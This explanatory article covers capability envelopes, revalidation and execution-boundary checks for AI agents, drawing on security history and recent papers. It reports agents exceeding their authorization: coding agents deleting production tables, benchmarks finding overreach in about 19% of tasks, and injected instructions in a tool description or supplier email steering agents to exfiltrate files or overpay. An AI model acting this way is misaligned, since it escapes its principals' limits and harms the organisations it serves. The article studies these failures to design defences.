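# Capability envelopes for AI agents and rechecking authority before they act

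## Delegated action and the gap between permission and execution

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it call tools and change things outside itself, such as by paying an invoice, deleting a record, sending a message or deploying a program. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. Because no person carries out each step, the principal has to decide in advance what the agent may do. A capability envelope is the explicit, enforced set of effects that an agent may produce for a task.

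When someone approves an action in advance, the facts behind the approval may change before the action takes effect. Revalidation means checking again, against current facts, that the permission still covers the action.

Ric Muro's *After ‘Allow’* gives an invented example from company purchasing. A procurement agent prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The company has already approved the supplier and verified its account, the invoice agrees with the purchase order, and the agent has authority to pay that much. The company's policy controls return ALLOW, and the payment enters a queue. Three minutes later, the supplier is placed under fraud review. Two minutes after that, the payment reaches execution. The approval was correct when it was given, because every condition held. But the payment will now go through unless the system checks the supplier's status again, and a system that treats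 ALLOW as final does not.

### From request to effect

A language model on its own produces text and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent works in a loop. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes the usual steps. A user states a goal in ordinary language, the agent splits it into subtasks and picks tools for them, and the host system permits or refuses each action the agent proposes. Whatever a tool returns goes back into the model's input and shapes the next proposal.

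The proposal is a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters. The call is text containing, for example, the name of a payment function, an account number and the figure 42,000. The effect, meaning the change outside the agent, occurs only after other software reads the call and carries it out.

The agent plans Muro's payment and issues the call, the policy controls allow it, the queue holds it, and then the payment system sends the money. The controls check permission before the payment enters the queue, but the payment system sends the money only after the queue releases it. When an agent reads a file, the effect follows the call so quickly that the gap hardly matters. With a queued payment or a software deployment scheduled for the evening, circumstances can change between the check and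 the effect.

### Ability and authority

An agent's authority is what someone has permitted it to do, which can easily differ from what it is able to do. When they differ, the agent can usually do more than anyone meant to allow.

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers on one team who ran coding agents with the per-command approvals switched off, because the confirmations interrupted their work. The same working environments held credentials that reached production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued commands that deleted whole tables in production. Both turned out to be scratch tables that the developers had created shortly before and meant to rebuild, so the commands lay within the agents' authority and the company lost no data. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before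 the command ran. The ability covered both. The authors work for a company that sells security products for coding agents, and they have not released the underlying records; they offer the case as an illustration and make no claim about how common it is. (Their own vocabulary can confuse. They write "effective authority" for what an agent can cause, which is ability, and "mandate" for what the evidence shows it was meant to do.)

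Limiting an agent's tools restricts what it can do, but does not settle whether it is authorised to take a particular action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) draws this distinction for individual calls. A company may decide to give its support agent a refund tool, but whether the agent may refund a given amount to a given destination in a given customer's session is a separate decision. If the software accepts any well-formed amount the model fills in, that decision is left to the model. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which tools and services an agent reaches, but do not establish that a particular call serves the task the user set. Shi and colleagues give the example of permission to read a mailbox, which covers both summarising meeting notes and collecting password-reset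 links.

Shi and colleagues offer a proof that no general method lets a principal vet an agent once, before it starts, and then trust it. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary computer program and to issue a forbidden delete command if and only if that program halts. A verifier that could correctly label every agent safe or unsafe would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Because the proof concerns only prediction, a guard can still wait for the delete command and refuse it. The result is therefore, if anything, a reason to check calls as they arrive.

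### Ideas from computer security

Computer security researchers worked on most of these problems decades before there were AI agents. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many jobs on one computer. In that design, each job has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies whether the job may read, write to or execute it. A job cannot access an object that is not on its list. A capability works like an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as proof of permission. *AgentCap* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, using signed tokens that are valid for one agent in one session and restrict, among other things, the action, resource, lifetime and budget.

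In AI research, "capability" means a skill, such as writing code or planning. In security, it means a token that grants access to a resource, and "capability envelope" uses this sense. A program's skill doesn't determine its access, so a very weak program can hold a token for an entire database while a highly skilled model may hold none. "Ability" is the safer word for the AI research sense.

Tickets need something to check them. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one machine. His panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to take over the system from inside. It recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any other program, data or device with a list of permitted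 references. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A reference monitor must check every access and be small enough to verify. Anderson showed how hard these requirements are to meet, using a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to that program's own memory, but the operating system suspended this check while it worked on the user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would answer this objection, but the monitor would then contain 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. An agent with a guarded payment tool and an unguarded command line has much the same defect if the command line can also reach the payment system.

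In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named two principles that run through later work. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, so every path an agent can take to a protected effect must pass through the check. Least privilege would not have stopped Muro's payment, because the agent's job is to pay approved suppliers within a limit. Complete mediation comes closer because it also applies to the release of the money, which a payment system leaves unchecked if it relies on an ALLOW stored five minutes earlier.

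Security engineers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, and Bishop and Dilger wrote about it in 1996. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by its name. If someone makes that name refer to a different file between the check and the open, the program writes to a file it never checked.

The supplier payment follows the same pattern as the file case, with two differences. First, an attacker in the file case usually has to hit a very short interval, whereas the payment sat in a queue for minutes and ordinary business made it wrong to send, with no attacker involved. Second, nobody swapped anything. The account, amount and invoice stayed the same, so a digital signature over the payment details would still have verified. The change was in a fact about the supplier, which was not part of the payment.

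### The authorization-execution gap

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, a May 2026 position paper by Wu, Liu and colleagues, defines the gap as the divergence between what a principal intends to authorize and what the agent ultimately executes. The paper assumes an honest principal and uncompromised enforcement software. It excludes "pure capability failure" (capability in the AI sense), where the permission is sound but the agent plans badly or picks the wrong tool.

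Wu and colleagues trace the gap to three causes, which they illustrate with a traveller, Alice, who tells an agent to book an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. First, her instruction is incomplete. It does not say whether the $250 includes fees, or what the agent should do if no such flight exists. Second, content the agent encounters can displace her instruction, as when a banner on the booking site recommends business class for $40 more and the agent treats this as her preference. Third, her constraints can be split up when several agents share the work. A planning agent applies the morning constraint, a ranking agent applies the economy constraint and picks a ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees while checking only that the seat is available and the payment goes through. Alice pays $263, which is over her limit, even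 though each step met the criteria of the component that took it.

Benchmarks suggest that agents often exceed their authorization even when no one is attacking them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents did so in 19.2% of assigned tasks. Completing a task did not mean the agent had stayed within its authorization, since 1,209 of 6,327 completed runs (19.1%) contained such behaviour. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases in which the agent can do the task properly or take a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For 86.18% of the tasks, they observed at least one successful run without a violation, so the tasks themselves seldom forced agents to overreach. However, both benchmarks count several kinds of overreach, so neither overall figure measures how often agents act on permissions that were once valid but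 have lapsed.

Muro's payment fits the definition of the gap, at least if the company never meant to pay a supplier under fraud review, but none of the three causes quite explains it. No web page misled the agent, and no handoff dropped a constraint. Perhaps the instruction was incomplete because nobody had written down "unless the supplier is under fraud review". But even with that condition, the payment would have joined the queue, because the supplier was clear at approval. A fuller instruction helps only if the condition is checked again just before the payment goes out.

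Wu and colleagues ask for a check at the point where a proposed action takes effect, which seems the right place. Their check compares the action with the scope of authority the agent worked out when it read its instructions. It would catch the fraud review if that scope included a condition on the supplier's status and the check looked up the status again instead of relying on the earlier answer.

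### The argument for revalidation

The argument has four premises:

1. A permission rests on facts.
2. Those facts can change before the action takes effect.
3. The agent, or the person using it, may not notice the change.
4. Some effects cannot be undone.

These points imply that a separate check, one that does not rely on the agent's own attention, should verify the relevant facts again before such an action goes through. If agents or their users reliably noticed that a supplier had gone under review, they could stop the payment themselves and a separate check would add little. If every effect were easy to reverse, a company could let the payment go through and recover the money afterwards. Wu and colleagues give reason to doubt that remedy: undoing an action is harder than doing it, some actions cannot be undone, and an agent's action may take effect before a human notices. Because only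 some actions are irreversible, the argument supports rechecking payments and deletions far better than it supports rechecking an unsent draft.

Not every change calls for a new check. Muro points out that the supplier could move its headquarters, replace its chief executive and rebrand without affecting anything the approval relied on, while a change to a single database field, the fraud hold, could overturn it. The facts that do matter also differ in how long they must remain true. A purchase order may only need to have been validly approved at the time, whereas company policy may require the fraud status to stay clear until execution. Muro compares this with the permits that hazardous industries issue for specified work. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns that a permit does not by itself make a job safe, and some of its guidance provides for withdrawing the permit and issuing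 a new one when conditions change.

A late check can still miss the relevant fact. In Uchibeke's design, which intercepts each tool call just before it runs, the same inputs always produce the same decision and the evaluation consults no outside state. That makes the decision predictable and easy to audit. It also means that a supplier's fraud status counts only if someone has made it one of the inputs and supplied its current value. (Uchibeke works for APort, a vendor in this field.)

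Muro adds a harder version of the payment example. Fraud status was clear at approval, but the service that holds the status does not respond when the transaction is about to execute, so nobody can tell whether the permission still stands. The system could proceed, evaluate the case again, hold the payment, refuse it or pass it to a person. Muro wants the company to choose among these options beforehand so that the agent does not have to improvise.

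## What a capability envelope contains and who sets its limits

The limits in a capability envelope must be explicit, which means written in a form software can read. They must also be enforced, which means software outside the model refuses any call that would break them. Each envelope covers one task, so the agent needs a new one for the next task even if its tools stay the same.

Companies also restrict agents through prompts and roles, which are easy to mistake for capability envelopes. If a prompt tells the model never to pay more than $50,000, the model will usually comply, but text in a supplier's email can override the instruction, and then nothing outside the model stops the payment. A role, such as accounts clerk, attaches to an identity and carries over from task to task. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the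 example of an internal audit agent that reads invoices and queries the company's accounting system. An ordinary access check confirms that the user may open the audit application but doesn't determine which invoices the agent may inspect on a given run.

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses but does not distinguish between different uses of them. A content filter searches the text going into or out of the model for attacks and forbidden material, so it will not catch a polite, well-formed instruction to pay the wrong account. Both are useful alongside an envelope, but neither records which effects the task requires.

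### Four parts and four nested sets

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) builds envelopes for coding agents and enforces them with a reference monitor called PORTICO. In the running example, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting from src/api.py into src/serialization.py. The initial envelope has four parts: tools, privileges (such as reading or writing), resources and conditions. Together they let the agent read and edit src/api.py and its test file, and run that test. A call is inside the initial envelope only if all four parts allow it.

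To apply the envelope, PORTICO translates each call into a description with six entries: the tool, the privilege, the resource, the kind of side effect, the purpose within the task and the current phase of the work. The tool's name alone is not enough, because a single shell command can delete a file, change a dependency and contact a server. PORTICO refuses commands it cannot classify unless someone explicitly approves them. The monitor relies on the contract for the task and on records the model cannot write, so the model's stated reason for requesting a file has no effect on the decision.

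Santos-Grueiro sorts the calls an agent might make into four sets, each lying inside the one before:

- A call is available if the agent's software has a tool for it.
- It is reachable if the surrounding system lets that tool get at the resource.
- It is admissible if the contract permits it, either now or after a further grant, which is a recorded permission for stated effects under stated conditions.
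- It is executable now if the agent holds a valid permission for it at this moment.

The repository also contains a packaging note, which is available and reachable but not admissible, because no rule covers reading it. The second source file is admissible from the start but not yet executable. The agent has to request it, and the monitor compares the request with a rule the contract's author wrote beforehand. If the rule matches, the file joins the innermost set, which is the agent's active authority, the part of the envelope it can use at a given moment. PORTICO removes the file once the tests pass.

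A fixed list of allowed tools cannot separate the note from the source file, because the agent reads both with the same tool. In a comparison Santos-Grueiro designed around this problem, agents finished all 20 runs under both the usual controls and PORTICO, but they made one forbidden detour in every run under the usual controls and none under PORTICO.

### An envelope for the supplier payment

Muro's $42,000 payment needs more fields than the coding task. An envelope for it might look like this:

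| Field | Entry for this task | A call the entry rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Settle one invoice, identified by number | Paying another invoice from the same supplier |
| Phase | Payment, after the invoice matches the purchase order | Paying while the match is still open |
| Tools | Read the invoice and purchase order; submit a payment | Using a command line |
| Effect type | Outgoing transfer | Changing the supplier's bank details |
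| Resources | The company's operating account; the supplier's verified account | Paying an account named in an email |
| Amount | At most $42,000, fees included | A transfer of $42,028 |
| Number of actions | One payment | Sending the payment again after an error message |
| Time | Until 6 p.m. today | A release tomorrow morning |
| Premises | Supplier approved; no fraud review; purchase order unchanged | Paying while the supplier is under review |

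The goal, phase, resources, effect types and number of actions come from the lease, a permission record that Zhang and Zhang propose in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026). They limit a lease by counting actions, but note that a designer can add a deadline. Effect type needs its own row because one tool can have several effects. For example, a payment tool may also be able to edit a supplier's record.

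Software can check most of the rows by comparing the call with the written entry, but the goal is harder to check. If it read "keep our suppliers paid", a program would have to judge whether this transfer serves it. The invoice number in this example avoids the need for that judgement. Zhang and Zhang keep such judgements separate from the mechanical checks and suggest choosing goals from a fixed list instead of writing them as free text.

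The last row differs from the others because a premise is an outside fact that the grant depends on, so checking it means reading a record that the call does not contain. If this row is filled in and the payment system rereads the fraud status at release, it can stop Muro's payment.

### The effect ceiling

An envelope that never changes will be either too small to finish a long task or too large for most of it. Zhang and Zhang show that the authority a task requires can rise, fall or change in kind as the work proceeds. A coding agent that has finished testing and now has to publish its changes needs permission for a remote update, even though its tools and model are the same. If it replaces a networked checker with a local one, it needs less authority than before.

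The obvious remedy is to let active authority follow whatever the task requires. But that depends on the agent's plan, and an attacker who has altered the agent's memory has altered the plan as well. Zhang and Zhang therefore have the principal fix an outer limit, the effect ceiling, when issuing the grant. Write B for the ceiling and P_prop for the authority that the running system proposes at time t. The active authority P_t is whatever the two have in common:

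P_t = P_prop ∩ B

Suppose B covers transfers of up to $50,000 to approved suppliers. The system proposes allowing transfers of up to $60,000 to the same suppliers, plus edits to their bank details. The intersection allows transfers of up to $50,000 to those suppliers and no edits to their bank details.

The grant also sets a starting authority below the ceiling and a transition envelope, which lists the changes to the agent or its circumstances after which the grant may remain valid. The system may narrow the active authority at any time. Any other change to that authority, including swapping one effect for another, requires the evidence that the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the principal can replace B.

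### The non-amplification theorem

From this rule Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent during a run, whether learned, accidental or planted by an attacker, can produce an effect beyond what the principal granted. The proof follows a single action through four sets:

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

Eff is the set of effects the action actually has, and Req is the set of effects the monitor has verified as requested. The first inclusion means that the action does nothing beyond its request. For example, the payment call moves $42,000 to the stated account and touches no other record. The second inclusion holds because the monitor admits a request only if the active authority covers it. The third holds because an intersection with B contains nothing outside B. The action's effects therefore lie within the ceiling. If every protected effect has to pass through the monitor, the effects of the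 whole run lie within it too.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. One is complete mediation, which an unguarded command line would break. Another is the first inclusion, which fails in an example Zhang and Zhang construct. In the example, a grant lets an agent edit and test code in a repository, with no network access. The agent's software then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor, and the agent calls the test runner with its output directed to that service. Because the monitor's records are out of date, it classifies the call as a local test, which the grant permits, and allows it. Data leaves the company, and the agent can repeat the process without limit.

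The third assumption is that all active authority, including authority one agent hands to another, stays below some ceiling the principal issued. An agent must therefore hand over no more authority than it holds, a requirement called attenuation. The fourth assumption is that the agent cannot modify the monitor. A longer version of the theorem also requires the monitor to charge each action to a single grant. Otherwise, an agent with one grant for large payments to supplier A and another for small payments to supplier B might combine them to justify a large payment to B.

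An agent can still cause problems while staying below the ceiling. It may misread its instructions and pay the wrong one of two similar invoices. It may also read a secret under one grant and disclose it in a message that another grant permits, because the theorem does not cover the flow of information between allowed effects. The theorem also does not limit how many times an effect occurs, because a set does not record repetition. Two identical payments both lie inside B, so the separate limit on the number of actions has to stop the second.

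Muro's payment also stays below a $50,000 ceiling whether or not there is a fraud review. A ceiling limits the damage an outdated permission can do, but does not detect that the permission is outdated. Zhang and Zhang's paper is formal, with no measurements and no general method for choosing B.

### Why a good record does not raise the ceiling

Many organisations would like to start an agent with little authority and give it more as it proves reliable. Under Zhang and Zhang's rule, a good record can widen the agent's active authority but cannot raise its ceiling, because the agent often helps to produce the record. Suppose a payment agent's limit starts at $5,000 per transfer and rises to $50,000 after twenty transfers without an error. An agent under an attacker's influence can make twenty correct small transfers to reach the higher limit. From the first day, the company can therefore guarantee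 only that a misused transfer won't exceed $50,000, whichever limit is in force.

Zhang and Zhang prove that, in general, if the agent's own conduct can satisfy every evidence rule, their analysis cannot certify any bound below the ceiling. Competence is also the wrong thing to measure when setting these limits, since a model that writes excellent code may still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

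A company can guarantee a lower limit by making any increase depend on something the agent cannot bring about, such as a finance manager's signature or an outside evaluation. If every transfer above $5,000 needs the signature, the agent cannot transfer more than $5,000 at a time until the manager signs.

Below the ceiling, evidence is still useful for keeping authority away from an agent that would probably mishandle it. Rough signals such as error rates are enough, because the ceiling holds even if the evidence is entirely false. But evidence accumulates and does not expire, so the active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any authority the agent has not used for a set number of steps. The agent can regain it the same way it first got it, so this reduces everyday exposure without improving the worst case.

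A principal can still read a year of records and issue a larger grant. The rule prohibits only an increase that the run itself can trigger.

### Permitted steps that add up

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that may transfer up to $50,000 at a time can pay a fraudulent demand for $200,000 in five payments of $40,000, each within the limit.

Different kinds of action can also combine. A file reader and a network tool may each look harmless, but together they let an agent send files out of the company. Zhang and Zhang also describe a slower case, which they call compositional drift, where the agent adds a software dependency and later edits a configuration file, and the two permitted changes together open a network path. Ideally the monitor would compare the ceiling with everything the agent could bring about through any chain of permitted actions. If the chain may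 include shell commands, that set can't be computed exactly because of the halting problem, so the monitor has to overestimate it and will refuse some harmless work. Zhang and Zhang call drift the main problem their model leaves open.

Tripathi and colleagues judge every action an agent takes, not just its final answer. They call an agent capable of a task if at least one sequence of actions reaches the goal, and reliably capable only if every action in some such sequence passes all ten checks. These include checks on role, data, tools, budget, human approval and the audit record. When two policies apply to the same action, such as the platform's and the team's, the software keeps only the tools that both permit, takes the smaller budget, and requires human approval if either policy does. They prove that this combination is the least restrictive one that satisfies both policies.

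Some of their checks depend on what has already happened in the run. Their budget, for example, is a running total of what the agent costs to operate. A running total of money paid out would catch the split payment in the same way. Calls that run in parallel could still overspend. If $50,000 remains and three calls start at once, each may be checked against the full $50,000, and together they could spend $150,000. Tripathi and colleagues have the software reserve a share for each call before it starts, so that the shares cannot add up to more than what is left.

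Another rule is meant to keep the agent from using up its budget without saving any usable work. Early in a run, the agent may search and plan freely. Once it has used a set share of the budget without saving a usable draft or checkpoint, the software steers it towards saving one. If it still hasn't saved one when it passes a higher threshold, the software refuses everything else. A web search that is allowed early in a run can therefore be refused later.

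A running total does not help with the file reader and the network tool, because neither uses up anything that matters. The rule has to depend on the order of actions, for example by blocking outside messages after the agent has opened a confidential file. This would also block many harmless messages. Labels that follow each piece of data would be more precise, but the software would have to track what the model does with the data it reads, which seems much harder.

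### Who writes the envelope

A person can approve each action as it comes up, which gives the closest control and the most interruptions. Salomon and colleagues describe developers who had switched these confirmations off. The person can instead approve everything for a whole session, but then there is effectively no ceiling, and the non-amplification theorem holds only trivially. Zhang and Zhang leave the choice between these extremes to product defaults, company policy or rules for particular kinds of task.

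Before a PORTICO run, someone writes a contract listing the files the agent starts with, the extra files it may request and the things it may never touch. For the timeout task, the prohibitions include the packaging note, changes to the list of dependencies and every network host. A compiler turns the contract into the initial envelope, the rules for making and ending further grants, and a set of general prohibitions. Santos-Grueiro reports that eight templates cover the 70 tasks in the collection, and that templates recovered 35 of 36 contract structures held back as a test. Someone writing a contract for a small coding task could therefore start from a template. But the study did not measure how long a contract takes to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one, which a company would want to know before adopting the method.

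*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the first draft of the limits for servers in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. Servers are the programs that offer these tools, and many run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges. *AgentBound* gives each server a manifest that lists which of 18 general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing network connections. GPT-5 mini produced five drafts of each manifest from the server's code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged them.

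The researchers did this for 296 popular servers. It cost $99.25, including a second pass with Android's full list of permissions for comparison. They then asked the developers of 96 servers to review the results, and those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. That is a good rate for a first draft, although developers who answer such a request may not be typical.

A manifest covers what a server needs to work at all, which is usually far more than one task needs. The user narrows it when the agent runs. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an agent writes documentation for a code repository, and the user limits write access to a single README file and network access to one documentation site. An attacker then plants instructions in a tool's description that tell the model to blank every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. Both steps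 fail because the source files are read-only and the address is not on the list. If the attacker had asked for false statements in the README, the software would have allowed them. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent misuse within the permitted limits. For example, a manifest for a payment server would include outgoing network access but nothing about invoices.

If the running agent set its own limits, the envelope would fail in the cases it exists for, because the agent's view of what it needs comes from the same memory, tools and web pages that an attacker may have reached. PORTICO lets the agent request more authority but not add a rule that would grant the request.

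Statistical estimates can have a similarly limited role. Tripathi and colleagues suggest using incident records to update the estimated likelihood of each kind of threat. The software then uses these estimates to rank the actions that policy permits and decide which ones a person should review. A high estimate can lead the software to refuse an action, but a low estimate never overrides a fixed rule.

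### Too wide or too narrow

Santos-Grueiro measured both errors in experiments that mostly used one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. The first group of experiments put tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach in 17 scenarios, each run five times. Agents with full access broke the contract in every run, those with a fixed list of allowed tools in 82% of runs, those in a sandbox in 86%, and those under PORTICO in none. The same contract supplied both the monitor's rules and the scoring, so the PORTICO result shows that the monitor enforced the contract but leaves open whether the contract was a good one.

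A second group of 37 tasks often required files beyond the starting set:

| Condition | Runs completed | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Initial envelope only | 21% | 100% |
| Initial envelope plus requests for more | 87% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 97% | 92% |

A narrow envelope on its own made the agent nearly useless for this work. Letting the agent request more recovered most of the loss but still left it ten percentage points below the fixed list. In some of the failed runs, the contract's extra grant was too small, and in others the agent had no way to request what it needed.

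Santos-Grueiro also tested agents on fourteen tasks in real open-source Python projects. The agents completed all of them without a forbidden effect under every condition, including full access, so the extra access did no harm there. Excess authority matters when something draws the agent off the task, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

An envelope that is too narrow is also easier to notice than one that is too wide, because the task stays unfinished and somebody complains. When the envelope is too wide, the task gets done and the excess authority may go unnoticed until an agent misuses it. For payments and deletions, that is a good reason to start narrow and let the agent request more authority. For drafting, where a person reads the result before anything leaves the company, the lost work probably does more harm than the excess authority. Constant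 refusals can also lead staff to widen a narrow envelope permanently.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

A sceptic may object that no contract can list every fact that matters. This is true, and Tripathi and colleagues say as much about their own system, whose guarantees are relative to the policy that someone has encoded. They split the risk into two parts:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong context) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | right context)

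"Context" here means the facts the software uses to make its decision. The first term covers errors in those facts, such as misclassified documents, outdated records and missing entries. The second covers wrong decisions made from correct facts. Their proofs address the second term, and no proof about the decision rule can reduce the first. They report that their software intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. They offer the split between the two terms as a way to interpret the remaining failures.

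The objection is stronger for some gaps than for others. An envelope lists what is permitted, so the software refuses any action that nobody foresaw. Unforeseen facts are more dangerous, since an envelope with no premise about fraud reviews lets Muro's payment through. The software doesn't catch mistaken entries either. When Santos-Grueiro altered the timeout contract so that it wrongly permitted the packaging note as an extra, the expected violation occurred.

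Under the ceiling, a payment made without knowledge of some relevant fact still cannot exceed $50,000 or go to an unapproved supplier. A broadly worded premise also helps. For example, "no open hold of any kind on the supplier's record" would cover a fraud review, a contract dispute or a sanctions query without listing each one. This works only if the people who learn of the problem enter the hold before the money leaves.

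## The execution boundary: the last point at which an action can be refused

A premise about fraud reviews can stop a payment only if software reads the supplier's record before the money leaves. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) defines the execution boundary as the last point at which a control can refuse a proposed action before it has an outside effect. The paper's specification, EBL-Core, sets out what software must check at that point. All four authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology.

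The position of the boundary depends on the effect. In Muro's example, the boundary comes when the payment system is about to send the transfer to the bank. The policy controls return ALLOW before that, and the payment then sits in a queue where the company could still stop it. If an agent runs a web search with a customer's name in the query, sending the query discloses the name, so a check on a later action comes too late.

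### Approving a plan, a login or a session

Most approvals happen well before the execution boundary and cover more than one specific action. A manager approves the plan "pay this week's invoices" before the agent has filled in the accounts, amounts and fees. A login token shows that the agent may call the payment service, but it works for every call the service accepts with that token.

Approval of a session has a similar weakness. Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, points out that a user who allows an agent to use tools for a session has not approved the details of any call, so consent given with a search in mind can end up covering a transfer. The consent can also outlast a change in company policy. Das wants a check immediately before each tool runs, so that permission to refund 12.00 cannot serve for a refund of 1,200.00. (The document is an individual's draft, submitted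 to the body that develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard.)

The earlier approvals are still useful because they keep most unsuitable requests from reaching the boundary. Das also treats a person's approval as one input to the later check.

### A fully specified action

EBL-Core starts from a structured statement of what the principal wants, including its purpose, its limits and the period in which it applies. The specification doesn't cover how a person's words are turned into that statement. If software misreads a clerk's request and names the wrong supplier, every later check can pass and that supplier gets paid.

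The agent then proposes a candidate, which is one action with every relevant detail filled in. For Muro's payment, those details are the source account, the destination account number, the amount, the maximum fee and the invoice. "Pay the supplier's usual account" is not a candidate, because it leaves the account to be chosen after the decision.

Software converts the candidate x into a standard form and computes a fingerprint from it:

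id(x) = Commit(Canon(x))

Canon produces the standard form and Commit produces the fingerprint, typically with a cryptographic hash. If any recorded detail changes, so does the fingerprint. The standard form prevents harmless differences in wording from changing it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of three requests to deploy the same payments service, one in plain English and two in different data formats, that all produce the same fingerprint. The conversion rules need care because if they dropped leading zeros from account numbers, two different accounts could share a fingerprint, and permission to pay one would cover the other.

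Agents that operate a web browser fit this scheme less well, because the effect of a click depends on how the page handles it. Das proposes treating each consequential form submission as a separate action and cancelling its permission if the browser moves to another site, but this still requires someone to work out what the form will do.

### Two policies and the evidence they require

Two policies apply to each candidate. The root policy holds limits that nobody can override in day-to-day operation, such as "approved suppliers only, at most $50,000". The operational policy holds a team's own restrictions, such as a second approver for payments above $40,000. Both have to permit the candidate. Each also lists the evidence it requires, and the operational policy may add to the root policy's list but may not remove, weaken or reinterpret anything on it. It follows that

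Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

where K is the root policy, P is the operational policy and ∅ means no operational policy at all. A team's rules can therefore only shrink the set of permitted actions. The result does not show that the root policy is a good one, and an administrator with the right to replace it can still do so.

EBL-Core gives each required item of evidence one of five statuses: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. Only valid evidence counts towards permission. If one database lists the supplier as clear and another lists a fraud review, the evidence conflicts and the software refuses the payment. In Muro's harder case, the fraud service does not respond, so the status is unknown and the payment does not go out. "Valid" means only that the evidence satisfies the declared rules about its source, subject and age, so a false clearance from the right source will pass.

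The full rule for a well-formed request is:

The check at the execution boundary returns ALLOW only if the candidate action fits the principal's statement, K and P both permit it, and all the evidence that K or P requires is valid.

The software must apply this rule using only the inputs it was given, which include the time, so two correct implementations with the same inputs will reach the same decision. If someone then fetches a newer clearance or fills in a missing field, the inputs have changed and the software has to decide again.

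### The release record, the grant and its redemption

The agent cannot act on an ALLOW decision alone. The software first writes a release record, which the specification calls an Execution Release Contract. It contains the candidate's fingerprint, the versions of both policies, the evidence requirements, fingerprints of the evidence and the other inputs, the decision and its reason, and a validity period. Staff can store and inspect this record without having authority to pay. A separate step uses the record to issue a grant, which covers one use of one candidate.

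To redeem the grant, the agent's software presents it with the action at the execution boundary. The boundary software checks that the fingerprint matches, both policy versions are unchanged, the evidence is still valid, and the grant has not expired or been used. A used, expired or revoked grant can never become usable again. EBL-Core also requires the checks, the use of the grant and the action's effect to happen in one indivisible step, which is hard to arrange when an outside bank makes the transfer.

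Suppose that, after approval, an email arrives with new bank details for the supplier and the agent edits the payment. The supplier, invoice and amount are the same, but the new account number changes the candidate's fingerprint, so the old grant does not work. The evidence in the release record concerns the old account, and nobody has yet verified the new one, though it may well belong to the supplier. The payment needs a new decision, which produces a new grant only if the new account has been verified.

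The specification's example works the same way. A company's treasury asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. The agent chooses to send 7,500 and receives a grant. If it then changes the recipient to Bob, redemption fails. It would fail even if the treasury had named both recipients as acceptable, because the decision covered only a payment to Alice.

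Muro's fraud review is a harder test because the payment does not change, so its fingerprint still matches. EBL-Core stops the payment only if the software at the boundary receives current information about the supplier. One way to provide it is to include the version number of the supplier's record among the inputs and read it again at redemption. A fraud hold changes the number, so the grant fails. Correcting a telephone number would also make the grant fail, because the basic version of EBL-Core requires an exact match. If the software reuses the old clearance before it expires, the payment goes through. The specification defines what has to match, but the company has to make sure the record is reread.

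### The prototype and its tests

Wu and colleagues built a small Python version of EBL-Core for transfers like the one to Alice. Its tests all gave the specified results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 34 fixed cases, including malformed requests, policy refusals and bad evidence | All 34 matched the expected decision and reason |
| 15 checks on altered records and on expired, revoked or used grants | All 15 matched |
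| 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem one grant | Exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial |
| 100 races between redeeming a grant and revoking it | No effect followed a revocation |

The third test matters for payments because a network error can easily make software send the same request twice. A serial number on the grant would not prevent a double payment if two machines could each accept the grant without checking whether the other already had. The prototype avoids this by keeping the status of every grant in one place, protected by a lock.

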